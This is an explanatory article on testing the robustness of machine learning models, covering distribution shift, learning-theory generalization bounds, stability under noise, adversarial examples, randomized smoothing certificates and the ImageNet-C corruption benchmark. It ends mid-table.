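# Testing the robustness of machine learning models: noise, distribution shift, rare cases and adversarial inputs

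## What does it mean to call a machine learning model robust?

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs differ from the data used to build and test it. Some differences are accidental, as when fog or a cheap camera degrades an image, or when a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's records. Others are deliberate changes made by someone who wants the model to fail. Researchers measure robustness in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

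### Training data, test data and their common source

A skin-lesion classifier, for example, is a program that classifies a photograph of a mole as "melanoma" or "benign". Its developers collect photographs with known diagnoses and split them into training data and test data. They adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers on the training data mostly match the diagnoses. They then use the test data to measure how well the model classifies photographs that played no part in its training. Training error is the share of wrong answers on the training data, and test error is the share of wrong answers on the test data. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test data from the same source as the training data.

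Test error is a good guide to future error only if the training, test and future examples are all independent draws from one probability distribution. Statisticians call such examples "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If this assumption holds and a model correctly classifies 90% of 1,000 test photographs from one clinic, its accuracy on further photographs from that clinic is very probably within about two percentage points of 90%. The calculation doesn't apply to photographs from elsewhere. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) therefore treats success within one distribution as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A model that fails on new patients at the original clinic will most likely fail elsewhere too, but success there doesn't guarantee success at other clinics.

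### How the data can change

Suppose the classifier moves to a new clinic. Let x be a photograph and y its correct diagnosis. The old clinic has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each combination of photograph and diagnosis. Distribution shift means that the new clinic has a different joint distribution. The standard names for types of shift depend on which part of the joint distribution changes.

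In covariate shift, the distribution of photographs, P(x), changes while the relation between photograph and diagnosis, P(y | x), stays the same. The new clinic might use another camera under yellower light, but a dermatologist would apply the same criteria to its pictures as before. The model may still fail, because its training data included few or no pictures like these and it may have relied on some feature of the old camera's images that happened to correlate with melanoma.

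In label shift, the mix of diagnoses changes but each kind of lesion looks the same, so P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not. Suppose the old clinic took referrals from other doctors and 30% of its lesions were melanomas, while the new one screens the general public and 2% of its lesions are. If the model recognizes 80% of melanomas and 95% of benign lesions at both clinics, its accuracy rises from 90.5% at the old clinic to 94.7% at the new one. But the share of its melanoma warnings that are correct falls from 87% to about 25%, which someone measuring only accuracy would miss.

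Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same photograph now has a different correct label. This would happen if pathologists at the new clinic classed as melanoma a group of borderline lesions that the old clinic recorded as benign. Stable predictions would then cause errors on these lesions, and resistance to blur or noise would not help.

An actual move usually mixes all of these. Distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies, and because most robustness tests keep the correct label fixed and so leave out concept shift.

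### A popular definition and its gaps

Under a popular encyclopedia definition, a learning algorithm is robust if either its test error is consistent with its training error or its performance stays stable after someone adds noise to the dataset. The source cited for this definition is a thread in the question-and-answer forum of ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. Researchers have studied both conditions seriously, but the definition's wording is too loose to serve as the basis for a test.

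Adding noise to "the dataset" could mean adding it to the training data or to the test data. If a developer adds noise to the training photographs, trains again and tests on clean ones, the results show how well the training procedure tolerates bad data. Adding noise to the test photographs of a finished model shows how well that model tolerates bad inputs. A training procedure may tolerate bad data but produce a model that fails on bad inputs, or the reverse.

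"Performance" is ambiguous too. It normally means accuracy, but many writers who speak of stability mean that the model's answer stays the same, right or wrong. Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and noise then turns 50 correct answers into errors and 50 errors into correct answers. Accuracy is still 90%, although one answer in ten has changed.

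It is also unclear why meeting either condition would be enough to make a model robust. At the screening clinic, a classifier that answers "benign" to every photograph misses every melanoma. It still meets both conditions, because its training and test errors are each about 2% and no noise can change its answer.

### A formal version: similar examples, similar losses

Learning theory has a precise version of the idea that test error should agree with training error. *Robustness and generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) starts from the premise that a model should have about the same loss on a test example as on a training example that resembles it. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

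The definition of (K, ε)-robustness divides the space of all possible examples, each a photograph with its diagnosis, into K separate cells. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example and any other possible example fall into the same cell, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. The division must not depend on the training set, but ε may, so an algorithm can be more robust on some data than on others.

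Xu and Mannor's first illustration is a classifier with a margin, which means that every training input lies at least a distance γ from the boundary where the model's answer changes. If the cells are so small that two inputs in one cell are never further apart than γ, and each cell has a single label, then any new example in the same cell as a training example gets the same answer and has the same correct label. The losses are therefore equal, and ε is 0. The algorithm is robust in their sense because its answer stays the same near the training points.

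From the definition they derive a bound. Let L be the model's expected loss on new examples, ℓ its average loss on the n training examples, and M the largest possible loss. If the examples are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − q,

|L − ℓ| ≤ ε + M √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/q)) / n ).

The proof splits the gap between L and ℓ into two parts. The first comes from differences in loss within a cell, which are at most ε. The second arises across cells because the share of training examples in each cell is not exactly that cell's true probability. A standard inequality for random counts limits the total discrepancy to the square root term.

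With 1,000 cells, 100,000 training examples, M = 1 and q = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.12, so the bound allows a gap of 12 percentage points on top of ε. This guarantee is loose but usable. However, the bound weakens as the number of cells, K, grows. Splitting the range of each of 20 input coordinates in half already produces over a million cells and raises the term to about 3.8, which guarantees nothing when the loss cannot exceed 1, and a photograph has many thousands of coordinates. *how to generalize algorithmically* (2018), a post on a Princeton blog, notes that K typically grows exponentially with the dimension and calls the bound "pretty weak", though it is positive about the framework. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) also lists the dependence on K among the framework's main disadvantages.

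Xu and Mannor also argue that a weaker form of their condition is necessary and sufficient for an algorithm's training and test losses to converge as data accumulate. The full (K, ε) condition is not necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalize well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust in this sense.

The theorem is of little use for the classifier at its new clinic. It assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. It also limits only the gap between the loss in training and the loss in testing. An algorithm with 40% error in both has no gap, but is too inaccurate for diagnosis.

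### Four quantities

Other definitions concern what happens to a trained model's answers when its inputs change. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents the main ones together. In the table, f is the model and f(x) is its answer to input x. P is a probability over examples (x, y) from the original distribution, and E is an average over a set of changes.

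| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | P[ f(x) = y ] | share of correct answers on unaltered inputs |
| Corruption robustness | E over c of P[ f(c(x)) = y ] | average share of correct answers after damage c, such as blur or fog |
| Prediction stability | E over t of P[ f(t(x)) = f(x) ] | average share of answers that a small change t leaves as they were |
| Adversarial robustness | P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b ] | share of inputs on which no permitted change δ causes an error |

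Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and b is the limit on it. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Corruption robustness and prediction stability are averages over changes chosen without regard to the model being tested. Ideally, each kind of damage would be weighted by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies, so Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet-C instead, a fixed test set of artificially damaged images. Adversarial robustness measures the worst case, in which an opponent who knows the model chooses the change. Because the opponent may also leave the input unchanged (δ = 0), adversarial robustness can never exceed clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that adversarial robustness became so popular a topic that "robustness" in the literature often refers only to it.

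Prediction stability is the only one of the four quantities whose formula leaves out the correct label y, so testers can measure it on photographs that no doctor has diagnosed. It also limits how much accuracy can be lost. If 97% of answers stay the same under a given kind of noise, accuracy under that noise can be at most three percentage points below clean accuracy, because only an answer that changes can go from right to wrong. But stability does not show that the answers were right. The classifier that always answers "benign" scores 100% on stability at the screening clinic. It also scores 98% on the other three quantities, because those three pool the rare melanomas with the common benign lesions. A model can therefore score high on all four and still fail on all the cases that matter most.

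Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as the minimum over δ of P[ f(x + δ) = y ], with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this is the model's accuracy when the single most harmful change is applied to every input. The usual measure, which the table uses, is accuracy when an opponent can choose a different change for each input. Suppose a test set has two photographs, and the permitted changes are to lighten or darken an image slightly. The model errs on one photograph only when it is lightened and on the other only when it is darkened. Applying the same change to both leaves one correct answer, so the literal formula gives 50%. An opponent who can choose a change for each photograph can make the model err on both, so the usual measure gives 0%. The usual measure is never higher than the literal one. Hendrycks and Dietterich also describe the perturbations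 as tailored to the classifier, but this does not make clear which reading they intended.

None of the formulas can determine whether a model is robust until someone specifies which changes count and how much performance loss is acceptable. Ben Braiek and Khomh include both in their definition, under which a deployed model is robust if variations from a specified domain of potential changes do not reduce its performance below a permitted tolerance level. They add that a system that supports clinical decisions should have much less tolerance than a spam filter.

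### Official definitions

Standards bodies define robustness more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report and the first part of the 24029 series published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, the report deals mainly with changes in input data, though the definition also covers such things as hardware failure. No test can cover "any circumstances", and the report sets out a more modest procedure, in which testers state their robustness goals, the metrics for them and the criteria for a decision before they begin testing.

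According to Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series (2023), which covers formal methods, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The draft of Part 3 (December 2025), which covers statistical methods, comes closest to filling the gaps in the encyclopedia definition. In the draft, stability means that the output does not vary under specified perturbations of the input, and it is only one of several robustness properties. For a test with Gaussian noise (random values from a normal distribution), the tester first sets a threshold for the permitted drop in performance, then adds the noise to the input data and measures the model's performance.

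The draft also distinguishes robustness within a system's intended domain, which includes outliers and other rare events, from robustness outside it. The second category includes familiar data in unfamiliar proportions. For example, a speech recognizer intended for equal numbers of men and women may perform differently if 80% of its users are men. ISO's project page for Part 3 lists the text as a final draft registered for formal approval, so it is not yet a published standard.

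Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act does not list robustness among its defined terms, but Article 15 describes it as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve it through technical redundancy, such as backup plans. The article covers adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, in its paragraph on cybersecurity, while the ISO/IEC draft places resistance to them under in-domain robustness. The same weakness can therefore fall under different headings in a compliance file and a test report. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the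 Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

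## Why is stability under added noise taken as a sign of robustness?

Testers use noise partly because it is the simplest change they can make to an input, but there are also mathematical reasons to treat stability under noise as a sign of robustness. A model's error rate under random noise often predicts the size of the smallest deliberately chosen change that will make it err. A procedure called randomized smoothing turns good performance under noise into a guarantee against such changes. Stability alone is not enough to show robustness, though, because a model can give the same wrong answer with and without noise.

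### Practical advantages

Every camera image contains some noise, because the number of photons that reach a pixel varies by chance and the camera's electronics add errors of their own. Sums of many small independent errors tend towards a normal distribution, so Gaussian noise is a reasonable first model of sensor noise. The model is simplified because testers usually add noise of the same strength to every pixel, while real photon noise depends on the pixel's brightness.

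Mild noise doesn't change the correct label. A photograph of a melanoma still shows a melanoma, so a tester can make a thousand noisy copies without asking a dermatologist for another diagnosis. The strength of the noise is a single number, σ, which the tester can raise gradually while plotting accuracy against it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Testers can also use the same noisy images for every model, because random noise isn't tailored to any of them, whereas an adversarial example exploits the weaknesses of the model that someone attacked to find it.

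The worst case is much harder to measure. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) points out that calculating adversarial robustness exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem for every test image, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Testers search for errors instead, and a failed search may show only that the search was poor. Several published defences had looked strong for this reason. They kept attack programs from using gradients (the slopes that show which way to change the image) but did not remove the errors. When Ford and colleagues tried these defences on images with Gaussian noise, they found no improvement over an undefended model, so a noise test would have exposed the problem before publication.

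### Noise in training as a penalty on sensitivity

The oldest mathematical argument concerns training. Bishop (1995) argued in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that adding a small amount of fresh random noise to each training input every time it is used has nearly the same effect as penalizing a neural network's sensitivity to its inputs.

Let y(x) be the network's output for input x, and t the target it should produce. The noise ξ has mean zero and variance η² in each coordinate, independently of the others. Training then minimizes the average of ½(y(x + ξ) − t)². For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

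y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Bishop puts this into the error and averages over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ cancel, because positive and negative values are equally likely to occur. Terms with ξᵢ² survive and contribute η². The result is the ordinary error plus η² times an extra term, which contains squared first derivatives and also second derivatives multiplied by y(x) − t. The part with second derivatives is awkward, since it can be negative without limit. Bishop shows that it drops out at the minimum. The best output for a given x is very close to the average target for that x, so y(x) − t averages to almost zero there. To find the best network, a developer can therefore minimize

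ordinary error + (η²/2) × average over x of Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

and add no noise at all. Adding a penalty of this sort is called regularization, and penalties on squared derivatives carry the name of the mathematician Tikhonov.

Suppose two pixels always have equal values in the training images, and the target is five times that value. A model that computes 5x₁ and one that computes 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ both fit the data perfectly, but the sum of squared derivatives is 25 for the first and 12.5 for the second. Because training with noise penalizes this sum, it favors the second model, which reacts less when something disturbs the first pixel.

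A model's response to a chosen change depends on the same derivatives. Let G be the length of the gradient, the square root of Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)². Small random noise typically moves the output by about ηG, and a small change of length b can move it by as much as about bG if it points along the gradient. Lowering G therefore reduces both effects. But in n dimensions a noise vector has a typical length of η√n, and a chosen change of that length along the gradient would move the output about √n times as far as the noise does.

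Bishop was interested in better performance on ordinary test data, not in attacks. His result requires noise small enough for the expansion to hold, a large data set, and a network flexible enough to fit the average targets. Many robustness tests use noise too strong for the approximation. He also derives a version for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in which the penalty weights the squared derivatives by the network's confidence.

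### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Many researchers were puzzled that image classifiers with high accuracy on clean images make mistakes after changes too small for a person to see. Ford and colleagues argue that anyone who had measured the same classifiers' error rates in noise should have expected these mistakes.

Their argument begins with a linear model, whose boundary between two answers is flat. Take an image that the model classifies correctly and that lies at a distance d from the boundary. Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. Gaussian noise pushes the image in a random direction, but only movement at right angles to the boundary can change the answer. That part of the movement is a normal random variable with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the image has. The model errs when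 it exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose the model errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23 from the original. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates, so a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The model gets 99% of these copies right but still errs on some image that is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

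The gap comes from high dimension. With only three coordinates, a typical noisy copy would lie 0.17 from the original, nearer than the closest error. Each further coordinate lengthens the noise vector but does not move the copy further towards the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of that length lies in directions that don't affect the answer, and only one copy in a hundred moves as far as 0.23 in the direction that does. An attacker who knows that direction can make the whole change in it.

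Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the rule holds for them. For each test image, they found the σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the model's loss. They tested ordinary models, models trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarial examples found during training. They also tested models on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most points lay close to the line predicted by the linear formula. The adversarially trained model departed from it most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

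The agreement is a tendency across many images, since each plotted point is the median of 50, and individual images can differ from it considerably. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But a search for any error found one at 0.024, where the model's answer was "indri", a kind of lemur. For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues report a 0.21% rate of "frog" answers at σ = 0.04, a predicted distance of 0.081 and an error found at 0.159. The first two figures are inconsistent, because a rate of 0.21% gives a distance of 0.115 and a distance of 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. Whichever figure is correct, the error found was further away than predicted. The distances found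 by search are also upper limits, since a better search might find a closer error.

The rule failed for an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The classifier withstood small worst-case changes, but under noise with σ = 0.3 it was only 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white at a threshold, which cancels small changes to any pixel and gives a boundary that is far from flat.

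Ford and colleagues also found that a model can do well on Gaussian noise and poorly on other image changes. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, an ordinary model was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained with noise at σ = 0.1 only 19.4%. A noise-trained ImageNet model correctly classified 57% of images with heavy Gaussian noise, but only 10% of published copies that had the same kind of noise and had also been JPEG-compressed, although a person can hardly see the difference. A new hospital's camera may change a picture in ways that resemble Gaussian noise even less.

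### A limit that holds for every model

For images that are already noisy, Ford and colleagues could replace the linear rule with a theorem. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell published in 1975, concerns any set E of points in a space with Gaussian noise around some centre. Here E is the set of inputs on which the model errs, and μ is the share of noisy copies that fall in it. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E is at most

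−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Nothing in this depends on how the model works. The name comes from an older problem about fences: among all fields of a given area, a round one needs the least fencing. In the Gaussian version, a flat-sided region is the one that stays furthest from the other points for its share of the probability.

With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the model. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searched for the nearest error to each copy, and found that their five models came close to this limit. Rearranging the errors could not have moved them much further from the noisy images, so developers would have to reduce the error rate in noise. Even for strong noise with σ = 0.6, that rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the median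 distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error can exceed 5.

The theorem applies to typical noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image itself. For example, a model could be right on every input within 5.71 of a certain CIFAR-10 image and wrong on everything beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is again 1%. A typical noisy copy lies only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 away from one. Geometry alone therefore doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist close to clean images. The evidence for that also comes from the experiments, which found that the boundaries of real networks look roughly flat at this scale.

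### Where the errors lie

If adversarial examples are just the nearest of a model's ordinary mistakes, one might expect them to occur on hard images, where people hesitate too. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable* with an artificial task called Squiggles, in which the model must decide whether a curve in a 60 × 60 pixel image crosses itself. A computer draws each curve from a list of numbers and works out the correct answer, so they could generate 66 million training images with reliable labels. They could also estimate how hard each image was from how much its curve would have to change before the correct answer changed.

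The trained network was 98.75% accurate, and its mistakes on unaltered test images were mostly on hard ones. About 53% of the misclassified curves lay within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. Adversarial changes to the pixels with a length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86% and worked on easy curves as well as hard ones. When the search could alter only the numbers that define the curve, so that every image was still a properly drawn squiggle, the most effective attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Kindermans and Staats conclude that most adversarial examples lie outside the set of images that the drawing process can produce, where training has given the network no guidance.

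A network trained on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 had an accuracy of 92.84% under the 0.15 attack. Its remaining errors were mostly on curves that were hard to judge anyway.

This seems to contradict Ford and colleagues, who argue that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of test error. But they mean error on noisy images, which are also outside the original data, and a network can make many mistakes on those while making few on clean images. The linear rule even fits the success of noise training on Squiggles. It implies that a change of 0.15 will not cause an image to be misclassified if the model misclassifies fewer than about 3% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.08. A network trained on 66 million noisy examples can plausibly reach that rate.

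The same training on noise helped much less with photographs, in Ford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These datasets offer far less data, and some ImageNet pictures have more than one reasonable label. A CIFAR-10 model trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. The defence also weakened when Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their squiggles and doubled the length of the attack to match. The noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%, and they do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely.

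### Turning noise into a guarantee

Noise can be part of a classifier as well as a way to measure its robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise to x many times, classifies each noisy copy with f, and returns the most frequent answer. Others had proposed this method earlier with weaker guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest possible guarantee.

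Suppose f returns A for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If an opponent shifts x by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too, and g still returns A as long as f returns A for more than half of the shifted copies. We know nothing about f except p, so the proof has to cover the worst classifier consistent with p.

That classifier would put its other answers where the shift does the most damage. Compare the density of the shifted cloud with the density of the original one. Their ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The most harmful region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, placed so that it contains a share 1 − p of the original cloud. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from the theory of statistical tests, makes this step rigorous.) The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After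 the shift it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ from the centre of the cloud, and the share of copies on which f answers A has fallen to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Within that radius, no change to x can alter g's answer.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. An attacker limited to this radius could change one colour value by 82 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about 2.6 steps each. With p = 0.99, the radius would be 0.58. The noise is far larger than either radius, with a typical length of 97 in a 224 × 224 colour image, which is why Cohen and colleagues suggest that it drowns out the attacker's small change.

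With several classes, if the runner-up has a share p₂, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The two-class formula is the same as the one for the distance to a linear model's nearest error, with 1 − p as the error rate. For a linear f, smoothing changes none of the answers and the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary.

The guarantee applies to g, not f. Suppose f misclassifies the clean photograph and everything within 0.001 of it. Almost no noisy copies fall in so small a region, so p is still 0.9 and the certificate is still valid. The smoothed classifier g labels the photograph correctly, but the base classifier f does not. A hospital that certified the smoothed version of its skin-lesion classifier but installed the base version would have no guarantee.

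Running g takes a lot of computation. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if every copy gets the same answer, certifying a radius near 4σ takes about 100,000 copies.

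A higher σ allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Ordinary models classify noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified to a given radius. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0.

### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later progress came from cleaning the noisy copies before classification. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, turns each noisy copy into a plausible clean picture, which an existing classifier then labels. The mathematics is unaffected, because the generator and the classifier together count as f. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the generator estimates the noise imperfectly, so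 the cleaned pictures differ from those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the estimation errors that most disrupted the classifier's predictions and trained it on the resulting pictures.

Another approach uses no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. If the winning class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can alter the prediction. The certificate is certain instead of highly probable, and it needs no sampling. The largest network in the paper has two billion parameters.

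The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Work | Type of guarantee | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | smoothing | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | smoothing with denoiser | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | deterministic | not given | 22.4% (41.0%) | not given | not given |

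The rows are not strictly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 100. With 100 pictures, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. That is too wide to confirm that Hedayatnia and colleagues had the best result, since the strongest earlier method in their comparison had 68% at a radius of 0.5. The improvement since 2019 is much larger than the margin. The deterministic network improved on earlier ones of its kind by eight points at a radius of 1.0 but remains below what smoothing achieved in 2019.

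*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius to narrow the gap between the robustness that smoothing can prove and the robustness seen in practice. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of noise with a local linear approximation of the model. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with certification almost ten times as fast. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take both an image and text. It certifies robustness only to changes in the image, because changes to words have no obvious equivalent of a small Euclidean distance.

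*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) adapts randomized smoothing to models with random outputs, and lists as a limitation that the certificate still applies only to the smoothed model. The method is therefore unsuitable where the output must match the original model's, as in simulations of physical systems. The paper also warns that running a large network repeatedly may take too much computation.

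### Stable but wrong

A classifier that always outputs "benign" passes every test of stability under noise. Its flip probability, the rate at which noise changes its output, is zero. Cohen and colleagues note that the smoothing formula gives any constant classifier an infinite radius.

The usual reply is to measure accuracy together with stability, as certified accuracy does. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a constant classifier would score only 10%. At the screening clinic, however, it would have a certified accuracy of 98% at every radius, so testers there also need to measure accuracy on melanomas separately.

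A less obvious failure is for a model to be too stable around a correct answer. Suppose someone turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 by changing five pixels by half the brightness scale, a change of length 0.5 × √5, or about 1.12. If a model classifies the 1 correctly with a certified radius of 1.25, it is guaranteed to classify the 7 as a 1 too. Hedayatnia and colleagues report results for handwritten digits at this radius. Whenever two images with different correct labels are closer together than the radius, a model that is right about one and stable around it must be wrong about the other. Tramèr, Jacobsen and colleagues studied attacks of this kind in *Fundamental tradeoffs between invariance and sensitivity to adversarial perturbations* (2020). According to Kindermans and Staats, these attacks change the true label without changing the model's answer, and human labellers judge whether an attack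 has succeeded.

Measuring accuracy on noisy copies does not catch this error if the tester gives each copy the original's label. The remedy is to limit the noise, and the certified radius, to changes that don't alter the correct label. On Squiggles, the researchers could recompute the correct label after each change to a curve, and they found that a tiny change altered it for some curves. Nobody can compute the correct label for photographs, so the limit depends on human judgement and will suit some images better than others.

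The limit also depends on resolution. If a tester adds noise with σ = 0.5 to a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and then shrinks it to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, the noise in the small picture has a σ of 0.125. A person can still recognize the object in the large picture at a noise level that would hide it in a small one. Two tests at the same σ are therefore equally difficult only if their images have the same resolution.

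## How is stability under noise and other image damage measured?

Testers usually take images with known labels, damage copies of them in fixed ways, and compare a model's answers on the originals and the copies. Many of these tests follow two test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. ImageNet-C measures a classifier's accuracy on damaged images, and ImageNet-P measures how often small changes alter its answer. Each combines many results into one score, which depends on the kinds of damage the designers included and how they weighted them.

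### What ImageNet-C contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied them to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which developers normally use for testing.

| Family | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise; shot noise, from the random arrival of light; impulse noise, which gives scattered pixels wrong colours |
| Blur | defocus; frosted glass; motion; zoom, as when a camera moves quickly towards an object |
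| Weather | snow; frost; fog; brightness |
| Digital | contrast; elastic distortion, which stretches or shrinks small regions; pixelation; JPEG compression |

Each type of damage has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The programs randomize the damage where possible so that, for example, no two images have the same fog.

All the images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network handled this extra damage badly.

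Developers may train on ordinary ImageNet images and on any other data, including images with other distortions such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They want to know how a model copes with damage it has not met before, and a model fitted to these particular types would look more robust than it is. For developers who need damaged images while adjusting a model, they supply four further types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. (Whether the 15 types are still unfamiliar to models trained on billions of web images is a separate question.)

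### Corruption error and its mean

Some types of damage are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s. The model's corruption error for that type is

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ].

AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a much deeper network, misclassifies about 71%. This is 80% of AlexNet's error rate, so ResNet-50's corruption error for this type is 80%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over all 15 types. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

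A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the model's clean error from each of its error rates, and does the same for AlexNet:

relative CE(c) = Σ over s of [ E(s, c) − E(clean) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ].

The table compares the two networks. The average error rates and the rows derived from them are calculated from the figures that Hendrycks and Dietterich give for each corruption type.

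| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% |
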